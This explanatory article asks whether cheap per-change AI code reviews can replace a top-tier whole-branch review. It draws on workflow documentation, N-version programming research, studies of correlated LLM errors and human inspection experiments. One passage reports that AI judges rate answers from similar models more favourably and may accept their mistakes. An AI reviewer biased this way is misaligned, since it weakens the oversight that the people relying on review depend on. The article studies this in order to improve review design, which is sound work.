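# Layered review of AI-written code: can cheaper review passes replace a whole-branch review by a top-tier model?

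## What the review layers are and what is being compared

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect, looking for mistakes, security holes and misunderstandings about its purpose. Until recently, both author and reader were people. Now a coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands) often writes the change, and another model session often reviews it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a figure from the code-hosting site GitHub that more than one in five reviews there involves an agent.

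Agents write code much faster than people can read it, so some teams now review it in layers. A cheap or mid-priced model reviews each small change as soon as an agent finishes it, and the strongest model available reviews the whole branch once before it is merged. That final review costs the most per word and comes when the team wants to finish. If the cheaper reviews already catch the same problems, the team can drop it. Whether they do depends on how much code the reviewer sees and how capable the reviewer is, two factors that most comparisons don't separate.

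### Commits, diffs, branches and pull requests

Most teams keep their code in git, a program that stores successive states of a project. Each stored state, with a note on what changed, is a commit. Comparing two commits produces a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them:

```diff
 def invoice_total(invoice):
-    return sum(invoice.amounts)
+    return sum(invoice.amounts) + invoice.tax
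```

Anyone can see from this that the total now includes tax. Nobody can see from it whether the amounts included tax already.

A branch is a line of development that the team keeps separate from the main version, usually with several changes on it. Merging a branch adds those changes to the main version, and a pull request is a proposal to merge. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes coding agent, notes in its documentation that `git diff main...HEAD` shows everything a pull request would contain.

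A pull request can hold anything from a one-line fix to a month of work, so "we review every pull request" doesn't specify how much code each review covers. It is clearer to distinguish a per-change review, which covers one commit, planned task or small pull request, from a whole-branch review, which covers all the changes on a branch together before the merge.

### The Superpowers workflow

Superpowers is a free set of written instructions that a coding agent loads before it starts work. Jesse Vincent and his colleagues at the company Prime Radiant maintain it, and it had about 271,000 stars on GitHub in August 2026. The agent asks the user what they want, drafts a specification and waits for approval before writing a plan. According to the README, each task in the plan should take two to five minutes and include exact file paths, complete code and verification steps.

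In a typical task from UT Austin's lecture slides *Superpowers*, an agent makes a program retry only the network requests that are safe to repeat. The task names two files. The agent adds a test for a request that must not be repeated, watches it fail, writes the smallest guard that works, runs the tests again and commits.

One model session, the controller, holds the plan and hands tasks to subagents, which are separate sessions that start without the controller's history and get only what it passes them. Vincent's *subagent-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)* specifies the stages. Before any coding starts, the controller checks the plan for contradictions and fills in a table with one row for every pair of tasks that share a file or an interface.

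Next, the implementer receives a brief with the text of its one task and any decisions it needs from earlier tasks. It never reads the whole plan. It writes tests and code, commits, reviews its own diff and files a report. Only one implementer works at a time, so task 5 starts from code that already includes the work from tasks 1 to 4.

A task reviewer then gets the same brief, the implementer's report, the project-wide constraints that bind the task, and a "review package". The package is a single file with the list of commits, a summary of the files touched, and the diff with ten unchanged lines around each edit (git's default is three). The reviewer gives separate verdicts on whether the implementer built what the brief asked for and whether the code is sound. Vincent announced on his blog, Massively Parallel Procrastination, that he had split these verdicts between two agents (*Superpowers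 4*, 2025). He later merged them again because he found a single reviewer faster and cheaper (*Superpowers 6*, 2026).

The limits on the task reviewer matter most here. Vincent forbids it to "crawl the broader codebase". It may open code outside the diff only to check a concrete risk it can name, for example by reading the callers of a function whose behaviour the diff changes. If a requirement depends on unchanged code or on another task, the reviewer marks it as unverifiable from the diff, and the controller has to settle it. The controller, which often runs on an expensive model, therefore does some of the cross-task checking, so the lower layer costs more and covers more than it appears to.

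Serious findings start a fix loop. The implementer repairs the code, and a re-reviewer checks only the listed findings and the diff of the repair. After three failed rounds, a new implementer using a stronger model takes over. After five, the controller decides what to do about any findings still open. Minor findings go into a running log.

When every task is done, the controller orders the whole-branch review. The reviewer gets a package covering everything from the commit where the branch began, along with the log of minor and unresolved findings. Vincent's rule is to "dispatch it on the most capable available model, not the session default". One subagent then fixes all the findings together, one re-review checks the repairs, and a person decides whether to merge.

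For task reviewers, Vincent instead sets a mid-tier model as the minimum and has the controller choose a higher-tier model for a risky diff. Nous Research documents a similar pattern for Hermes, with two reviewers per task and an integration review at the end.

### What a reviewer can miss

Suppose a branch holds ten real defects, and a reviewer files eight reports, six of them right and two of them false alarms. Its recall, the share of the real defects that it reports, is 6/10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real defects, is 6/8, or 75%. Higher recall tends to come with lower precision, because a reviewer that reports every suspicion finds more of the defects but also raises more false alarms. Osmani cites a benchmark in which the commercial tool Greptile caught about 82% of the bugs and its rival CodeRabbit caught 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms.

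Recall is the harder of the two to measure because it requires knowing how many defects there were. Experimenters often deliberately insert defects, called planted defects, so that they have a known number to measure against.

A single recall figure also doesn't show which kinds of defect a review missed. Four kinds matter here, and a small invoicing program illustrates them all. In the code below, a plus sign marks a line that a change adds.

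A local defect is one that a reviewer can recognise from the changed lines alone:

```
+ for i in range(1, len(invoices)):
+     total += invoices[i].amount
```

Python counts from zero, so this total leaves out the first invoice. No other file is needed to see it.

A contextual defect shows only to someone who also reads code that the change did not touch. The tax example becomes one if the rest of the program looks like this:

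```
+ return sum(invoice.amounts) + invoice.tax       (the change)
  amounts = [with_tax(line) for line in lines]    (untouched, in another file)
```

The customer now pays tax twice.

A cross-change defect arises from two or more changes together, each of which looks correct alone:

```
task 2:  + cache[invoice.id] = render(invoice)
task 5:  + if current_user.is_staff: page += invoice.notes
```

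Task 2 stores each finished page so the program doesn't have to build it again, which is harmless as long as every user gets the same page. Task 5 adds internal notes to the page when staff view it. After a staff member opens an invoice, the next customer who opens it gets the stored copy, including the internal notes.

An omission consists of missing code:

```
route("/invoices/<id>",     require_owner, show_invoice)
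route("/invoices/<id>/pdf", send_pdf)
```

A route is an address at which a web program answers requests. Here the program checks that the visitor owns the invoice before showing the page, but sends the PDF to anyone who requests it.

Omissions can overlap with the other kinds, because what is missing doesn't determine where the evidence lies. If one change adds both routes, the gap is visible in the diff. But if a later task introduces the ownership check and adds it to every route except one, the forgotten route has no changed lines. It may not appear in that task's diff, so a reviewer reading the diff would have to think of code it doesn't show.

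### Seeing one change and seeing the repository

"Narrow" review covers two rather different situations. Some reviewers see only the diff, while others are assigned one change but can open the rest of the repository (the project's full set of files). Both perform a per-change review, but the second group has a much larger scope (the code and documents a reviewer is given or can open).

The cached invoice shows the difference. At task 2, neither reviewer can find the defect because the staff notes do not exist yet. At task 5, the diff-only reviewer sees only a sensible condition, while the reviewer with repository access can look up what happens to the finished page and find the cache. When tasks run in order, a per-change reviewer can see earlier changes but not later ones, so the only task review where a defect involving two tasks can be found is the later one. A whole-branch reviewer sees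 both changes together.

A reviewer that is allowed to open any file may still not open a relevant one if it has no reason to think that file matters. Vincent's task reviewers are also instructed not to search without a reason, so they fall somewhere between the two situations.

Reviewers sometimes need to see project documents as well as code. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives a course example of a page element that fetches new data every time it appears. The code looks ordinary, but it is wrong because the project's plan requires caching to stay within another service's limit of 50 requests a second. A reviewer with only the diff would not see the plan.

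A review labelled "per-change" may cover more than one change. Massively Parallel Procrastination lists a bug, fixed in June 2026, that sometimes made Superpowers' task reviewers review the whole branch. Any test of per-change review should check what the reviewers actually opened.

### Model tiers and what they cost

A model's tier is its rank in its maker's range by capability and price. Makers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, with separate rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same standard rates as each other for the mid tier and for the top tier. The two companies' cheap-tier rates also match, based on the price OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Luna in September.

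| Tier | Anthropic | OpenAI | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Mid | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Top | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

Anthropic also sells Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, between the mid and top tiers. The top tier costs four times as much as the mid tier, which costs twenty times as much as the cheap tier, so the saving from "cheaper reviewers" depends heavily on which tier a team means. Haiku's rates rise fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic recommends the model for classification, extraction and routing, which are quite different tasks from finding security holes.

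Vincent defends using at least a mid-tier model partly on cost. He writes that the cheapest models routinely take two to three times as many turns on multi-step work and end up costing more. That is hard to believe for a short review, given a twentyfold gap in list price. Quality may be a better reason to require a mid-tier model.

### Opposite corners

Scope and strength can vary independently, which gives four arrangements. The costs in the table assume a branch of ten tasks. Each task review uses 15,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, and a whole-branch review uses 120,000 and 6,000. These figures are invented, and real bills will be higher because reviewers work over several turns and reread material.

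| | Cheap model | Top-tier model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Cheap model reviews each change: about $0.03 for all ten | Top-tier model reviews each change: about $2.00 for all ten |
| Whole-branch scope | Cheap model reviews the branch once: about $0.08 | Top-tier model reviews the branch once: about $1.20 |

The comparison teams usually make is between cheap per-change review and top-tier whole-branch review. Those are opposite corners of the table. Suppose the cheap per-change reviews find 40% of the defects and the top-tier whole-branch review finds 70%. At least three states of affairs fit those two numbers:

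| What explains the gap | Narrow, cheap | Narrow, top | Whole branch, cheap | Whole branch, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength alone | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Scope alone | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the two together | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The practical advice differs by row. If strength alone explains the gap, having a strong model review every change would work as well as the final review, but on these figures it would cost more. If scope alone explains it, the team can keep the final review and have the cheap model do it for eight cents. In the last row, nothing else can replace the expensive review.

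To put it as a sum, write R for recall. Then

R(whole, top) − R(narrow, cheap) = [R(narrow, top) − R(narrow, cheap)] + [R(whole, top) − R(narrow, top)]

The first bracket is the gain from using a stronger model at narrow scope, and the second is the gain from widening the scope to the whole branch with the top-tier model. Both contain R(narrow, top), so an experiment that omits that arrangement cannot measure either gain. The total difference can also be split using a whole-branch review by the cheap model as the intermediate step. If the two splits give different gains for strength and scope, the two factors interact.

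Counting what each layer finds in a working pipeline does not solve the problem, because by the time the final reviewer starts, the fix loop has already removed the defects that the task reviewers caught. If the task reviewers caught eight defects and the final reviewer finds two more, the team would have shipped those two without the final review, but the count doesn't show how many of the original ten the final reviewer would have found alone.

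## What repeated narrow reviews can and cannot catch in theory

At the invented costs above, a team could put its whole branch through cheap per-change review more than forty times for the price of one top-tier whole-branch review. Repetition helps find some defects, since each round might catch some of what earlier rounds missed. It doesn't help find others, so even many cheap rounds might not make the expensive review unnecessary.

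### The detection formula

Suppose a reviewer finds a particular defect with probability p, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If a second pass is independent of the first, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other, both miss the defect with probability (1 − p)². After n independent passes,

P(at least one pass finds the defect) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each pass independently has a 50% chance of finding a defect, two passes find it 75% of the time and three passes 87.5%. If the chance is 20%, two passes find it 36% of the time and three passes 49%. If the chance is zero, no number of passes will find it.

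A pass here means one reading of the change that contains the defect. In one round of task reviews on a ten-task branch, each local defect gets a single pass, because only one of the ten reviewers sees the lines that contain it.

For a defect whose evidence lies outside everything the reviewer reads, p = 0 is the right value, even though a reviewer can always guess. In the cached invoice page example, the reviewer at task 2 sees the same diff whether or not task 5 will later add staff notes to the page. The reviewer might warn that caching could leak private data, but would give that warning just as often on a branch where every user sees the same page. More passes would produce more lucky guesses and more wrong ones in the same proportion.

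For a branch with several kinds of defect, the expected number found is the sum over kinds:

Expected number found = Σ N_k × [1 − (1 − p_k)^n]

N_k is the number of defects of kind k, and p_k is the chance that one pass finds a defect of that kind.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A large branch holds 60 local defects, 30 contextual defects and 10 cross-change defects. A cheap per-change pass finds 50% of the local ones, 20% of the contextual ones and none of the cross-change ones. A top-tier whole-branch pass finds 60%, 50% and 50%. If all passes are independent, the formula gives these expected counts:

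| Reviews | Local (60) | Contextual (30) | Cross-change (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap pass | 30 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| Two cheap passes | 45 | 10.8 | 0 | 55.8 |
| Ten cheap passes | 59.9 | 26.8 | 0 | 86.7 |
| One top-tier pass | 36 | 15 | 5 | 56 |
| Two cheap passes and the top-tier pass | 54 | 20.4 | 5 | 79.4 |

Two cheap passes catch almost as many defects in total as the top-tier pass (55.8 against 56), but they catch none of the cross-change defects. Ten cheap passes catch about 87 defects in total, and still none of the cross-change ones. A team that counted only total findings would wrongly conclude that two cheap passes and the top-tier pass were interchangeable.

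A top-tier pass after two cheap ones catches 23.6 more defects, of which 9 are local, 9.6 contextual and 5 cross-change. After ten cheap passes, it would catch only about 6.6 more, 5 of them cross-change. So as the cheap passes catch more, the final review produces fewer findings and looks less worthwhile, even though it catches just as many cross-change defects.

### Hard defects stay hard

Assuming that passes are independent overstates the benefit of repeating them. Suppose a cheap pass still catches 50% of local defects on average, but has a 90% chance of catching each defect in the easier half and a 10% chance for each in the harder half. Two passes then catch 99% of the easier half and 19% of the harder half. That is 59% overall, compared with 75% under the simple formula.

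If one pass has missed a defect, there is a 90% chance that the defect belongs to the hard half, so the second pass has only an 18% chance of finding it. In the worked example, two cheap passes would now catch 35.4 local defects instead of 45, and their total would fall from 55.8 to 46.2. Their apparent tie with the top-tier pass depended on the assumption that passes miss defects independently. Ten passes would catch 83% of the local defects instead of 99.9%.

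The mathematics behind this comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side and the majority's output counts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed what happens when such versions fail together. Their model starts from the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Write θ(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs whose authors never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

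P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even programs that fail independently on each given input tend to fail together on a random input.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends this result from writing programs to finding defects in one program. Defects take the place of inputs, and θ becomes the chance that a pass misses a given defect. In the example, θ is 0.1 for half the local defects and 0.9 for the rest. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16, so two passes both miss a defect with probability 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, which again leaves 59% caught. The paper proves that,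 for any procedure applied twice, assuming independence underestimates the share of defects left behind whenever defects differ in difficulty, and never overestimates it.

Using a different kind of reviewer for the second pass can help. Littlewood and Miller generalised the earlier model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions that come from different methods. For two reviewers A and B, the equation becomes

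P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if both reviewers have trouble finding the same defects. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, in which case the pair catches more than independence predicts. As an extreme example, suppose one reviewer finds 90% of the defects in one half of the set and 10% in the other half, while the second reviewer does the reverse. Each finds 50% on average, but together they catch 91%.

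Littlewood and colleagues had some data on real fault-finders. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs; 27 of them read the code and 36 ran functional tests. On the second program, only 15% of the readers missed one of the faults, while 94% of the testers missed it. Another fault defeated 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From the miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what two passes would leave behind:

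| Two passes over the program | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Reading once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Mixing the methods did better than repeating either one on both programs, even though testing was the weaker method and the covariance on program 1 was slightly positive. However, nobody performed the second passes, there were only sixteen faults, and reading and testing differ far more than two language models reading the same diff. The result is still a reason to use a second pass for a different method before repeating the first. Littlewood and colleagues prove that one pass of each procedure beats two passes of either when two passes of one would do as well as two passes of the other, but adding a much weaker second reviewer can be worse than repeating the stronger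 one.

### Programs written apart that fail together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference version.

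Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number to expect if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so common teaching was an unlikely explanation. They warned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others.

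Redundancy helped on average in this experiment, though less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems in which three of these programs voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, so people misread the experiment when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that redundancy is useless. Some of those trios, however, were less reliable than some of the single programs, so redundancy did not guarantee an improvement for any particular combination.

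*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, these had 429 coincident failures, against about 115 expected. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

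Using different programming languages seems to have done very little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Shape of Code counts 426 coincident failures among the Pascal programs alone, and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. If these are the same failures that Ron and colleagues counted, at least 416 of the 429 inputs made two or more programs fail in each language. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Layered review carries a similar risk, because a task reviewer reads the same brief as the agent that wrote the code and may misread it in the same way.

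### How alike are the errors of language models?

The size of the problem depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

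Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more with each other than models from different companies did, and that accurate models agreed more than weak ones, even after controlling for company. A third data set, in which 20 models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs, showed a similar pattern.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

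κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that observed agreement equals chance agreement. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

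In the same study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. A model reviewing code also has no answer key, so it may be too ready to accept mistakes made by a model that resembles it.

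These two measures don't translate directly into missed defects, though. Both depend on which wrong answer a model chooses, while a reviewer that misses a defect simply fails to mention it. The more relevant quantity is how often two models fail on the same item. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports this for five models on 500 calculation problems, with correlations between about 0.38 and 0.65. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of the defects and the correlation between their misses is r, then

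P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

For two reviewers that each find half the defects, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Share found by at least one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.38 | 65.5% |
| 0.64 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 52.5% |

The invented split between easy and hard defects implies a correlation of 0.64, near the top of the range that *The ORCA Benchmark* reports for different models. This makes the drop from 75% to 59% a plausible guess, but the benchmark uses calculation problems, which are very different from code review.

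Repeating the same model is likely to be worse than mixing models. On numerical estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two answers from the same model, and 0.59 between those from different models. On another data set, the figures were 0.73 and 0.37. These correlations describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so they can't be used directly in the table, but the gap is large on both data sets.

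In code, too, solutions from different models fail more independently than solutions from one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority votes among three solutions achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompting strategy, so giving one model several differently worded review prompts may add little independence.

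Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that choosing the most accurate models produces the best group only if their errors are independent. When errors correlate, adding another accurate model may barely improve the group.

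None of these studies measured reviewers looking for defects in code. Their results are a reason not to assume by default that reviewers' errors are independent, but a team would have to test its own reviewers on known defects to measure how correlated their errors are.

### Pooling findings and requiring agreement

So far, a defect has counted as found if any pass reports it. This is pooling, and it collects false reports too. Suppose each cheap pass in the worked example also files 12 false reports, different ones each time:

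| Cheap passes pooled | Real defects found | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| 2 | 55.8 | 24 | 70% |
| 10 | 86.7 | 120 | 42% |

Later passes find fewer new defects but keep producing false alarms. The tenth pass adds less than one new defect on average, along with 12 more false alarms. Somebody must also merge the duplicates, because ten passes produce about 360 correct reports of the same 87 defects.

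A team can instead act only on findings that two reviewers report separately. That removes false reports that occur at random, but it squares the detection probability. A contextual defect that one cheap pass finds 20% of the time survives a two-pass agreement rule 4% of the time. With independent passes, the worked example becomes:

| Rule | Local | Contextual | Cross-change | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
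| Both of two cheap passes | 15 | 1.2 | 0 | 16.2 |
| At least two of three cheap passes | 30 | 3.1 | 0 | 33.1 |
| Both the cheap pass and the top-tier pass | 18 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

Three cheap passes under a majority rule find fewer defects than one cheap pass alone. A majority vote raises recall only for defects that a single pass finds more than half the time. In the last row, the agreement rule discards all five cross-change defects that the top-tier reviewer found, because a per-change reviewer cannot report them.

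Correlation between the reviewers changes this trade-off. If both cheap reviewers find the same local defects easy to catch, as in the split between 90% and 10%, they agree on 24.6 defects on average instead of 15. But Kim and colleagues found that models tend to choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that two reviewers may also raise the same false alarm, and their agreement would make it look well supported.

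*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much the results of pooling answers and taking a majority vote can differ. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Nobody could reach 98.4% in practice, because the answers alone don't show which model is right. Pooling is more practical in code review, because a team can often verify each finding by writing a failing test or tracing the code. Verification differs from requiring reviewers to agree, because the second reviewer is given the claim and the relevant files and doesn't have to find the defect independently.

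### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes a fixed set of defects. In a real fix loop, agents repair the code between passes, and a repair can introduce new defects or make existing ones easier or harder to find. The counts also give every defect equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a procedure can be good at finding faults but do little to improve reliability if those faults rarely cause failures. Five cross-change defects may therefore matter more or less than twenty local ones.

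Repository access makes a larger difference, because it can raise p above zero for contextual and cross-change defects. Suppose the reviewer of the later task has a 10% chance of opening the file that reveals a cross-change defect and recognising the problem. Two independent passes would find 19% of such defects, and ten would find 65%. The gain is smaller if only some defects leave a clue in the diff that prompts the reviewer to look. If half do and have p = 0.2, while the rest have p = 0, the average is still 10%, but ten passes would find only 45% of the defects, and further passes could not raise that above 50%.

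A reviewer reading a whole branch may give each line less attention, which the formula ignores unless p changes with scope. For example, the same model could find 80% of local defects when it reads one change but 60% when it reads everything. With 60 local defects, the whole-branch review would miss 12 more of them, though it could also catch cross-change defects. Trials that hold the model fixed and vary the amount of code could measure how much detection real models lose, if any.

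## Studies of human reviewers who read code in parts

People read code slowly, so they have always had to review large programs in parts. Guidelines for inspection, a formal review in which people search a document for defects, recommend reading roughly 90 to 200 lines of code an hour. Researchers have tested which defects reviewers miss when they see only one part of a program, and whether adding reviewers or giving each one a different viewpoint helps.

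### Defects with evidence in several classes

Programs in languages such as Java consist of classes, each of which combines data with the methods (named operations) that work on it. These methods often call methods in other classes, so the evidence for a defect can be spread across the software. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood called such defects "delocalised" in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*. Most delocalised defects are contextual defects in the sense used here.

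*Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes the experiment behind that paper. Forty-one third-year students at the University of Strathclyde each had up to two hours to find ten defects in about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library system that the students had programmed themselves, and the students also had a specification and a class diagram. The 18 students who read one version of the code found 6.3 defects on average, and the 23 who read another version, with mostly different defects, found 6.7.

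Nine of the twenty defects required information from outside the 200 lines. The students' detection rates, which Dunsmore reports for each defect, average 51% for those nine and 76% for the other eleven. Among the nine, every student found the defect that contradicted both the class diagram and common sense about libraries, but none found a subtle one about deleting items from a list while stepping through it. That defect was in both versions, so it counts twice.

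Half the students missed this one, shown here in simplified form:

```
if (today.after(reservation))             (as written)
if (today.after(reservation.getDate()))   (as intended)
```

The program should delete reservations whose date has passed, but the code compares today's date with the whole reservation. Java accepts this because `after` takes any object, but `after` returns false for anything that isn't a date, so the program never deletes expired reservations. To see the mistake, a reader has to know how `after` behaves and what a reservation contains, and the method shows neither.

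The students recorded when they found each defect, and the times suggest that most of them read from top to bottom without jumping to the definitions of the methods being called. A reader who does this has to guess what those methods do. Following every reference isn't practical either, since by Dunsmore's estimate it could turn 200 lines of reading into about 2,000. Cooper (2010) notes that it is unclear how far an inspector should pursue one concern before the harm of neglecting the others outweighs the benefit.

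Dunsmore also surveyed 13 professionals. Twelve said that the defects that caused problems had their evidence spread over several classes, and none chose defects with all the evidence in one method. The sample is small, and the answer options came from the experiment.

The students had access to the missing information, so they were more like a reviewer who is assigned one change but can open the repository than one who sees only the diff. In a second experiment, they could open all the surrounding program's code and the Java documentation. For most defects, no more than a quarter of the students who read the relevant documentation found the defect, so opening the right file was not enough. No group in these experiments reviewed a whole program, so the results can't show how much a wider assignment would have helped.

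### Reading techniques designed for the problem

In Dunsmore's first remedy, a systematic technique, inspectors start with the classes that depend least on others. They write a short summary of what each method does, following calls to other classes where necessary. Later inspectors can then read the summaries instead of the code.

Fifty-three students tested the technique on two extensions to a hotel booking program. Each student inspected one extension in their own way and, two weeks later, the other using the technique. With the technique, the average number of defects found rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 13 on one extension and from 3.0 to 3.4 out of 10 on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Students using the technique found three delocalised defects that nobody had found by reading freely, though only 12%, 18% and 32% of them found these defects. Every student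 used the technique second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

However, students reading freely were much better at finding one defect, a call that passed its arguments in the wrong order to a method that systematic readers had already inspected. Of the students reading freely, 75% found it, compared with 32% of the systematic readers. Dunsmore suspects that the fixed order discouraged systematic readers from looking back.

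A third experiment compared three techniques on a new program with 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. Sixty-nine students, 23 for each technique, had 90 minutes. One group used the systematic technique. Another used a checklist with questions such as whether a method uses all its parameters. The third traced use cases, which describe how someone uses the system, through the code. The percentages below are averages of the detection rates for individual defects.

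| Technique | Defects found per reader | Local defects found | Delocalised defects found | False reports per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 62% | 45% | 3.4 |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 42% | 46% | 3.2 |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 46% | 38% | 2.9 |

The difference between the techniques was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Dunsmore concludes that the systematic technique dealt better with delocalised defects. Systematic readers found each of five of the eight delocalised defects more than 60% of the time, while checklist readers found three that often. But on average, the two groups found almost the same share of these defects. The gap between detection rates for local and delocalised defects was smaller for systematic readers mainly because they missed more local defects.

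The checklist had an advantage that would be hard to repeat on new code, because Dunsmore wrote its questions from the defects in the first two experiments, and eleven of the fourteen new defects were similar in style. Its specific question about parameters helped greatly, as 83% of checklist readers found a parameter that the code should have used but didn't, compared with 26% and 22% in the other groups. For a missing method call, the rates were only 26% for the checklist, 30% for use cases and zero for the systematic technique. Dunsmore argues that the best way to find an omission is to compare the code with an independent account of what it should do, such as a use case.

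Dunsmore recommends teams that combine at least two techniques, but his own figures support this only weakly. If readers miss each defect independently, three checklist readers would together find about 10.9 of the 14 defects, and a team with one reader per technique would find about 10.4. The mixed team replaces two checklist readers with readers using less effective techniques, and the variety doesn't quite compensate. All 69 students missed one defect, which involved a library class, so any team of similar readers would probably miss it too.

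### One viewpoint per reader

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the whole document but concentrates on what matters to one person who will depend on it, such as a tester, a developer or a user. The reviewer extracts the information that person would need and then answers questions about it.

In a study published in 1996, Victor Basili and colleagues tested the method on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who read software requirements rather than code. The Shape of Code's *The empirical investigation of perspective based reading data analysis* (2015) describes the design, which used two NASA specifications and two generic ones, for a bank machine and a parking garage, all with planted faults. On the first day, each developer read one document of each type using their usual technique. On the second day, they trained in perspective-based reading and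 then read the other two.

All the statistically significant differences that Basili and colleagues found favoured the new method, and the benefit was clearer on the generic documents than on NASA's own. But every developer used the new method second, after a day's practice at finding faults. The experimenters could hardly reverse the order, because people can't unlearn a new technique before being tested on their usual one.

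Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich tested the method on code, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in one study and two replications. Teams using different perspectives found more distinct defects than teams using checklists, with less effort per defect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Dunsmore's result, since his checklist was unusually well matched to the defects.

The benefit of perspective-based reading may not come from the variety of viewpoints. An experiment published in 2000 split 30 people into three groups of ten, and each group read requirements from a different perspective. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. Perhaps perspective-based reading works mainly because it gives readers something active to do. If so, narrow AI reviewers with different job titles may find more of the same defects than their titles suggest.

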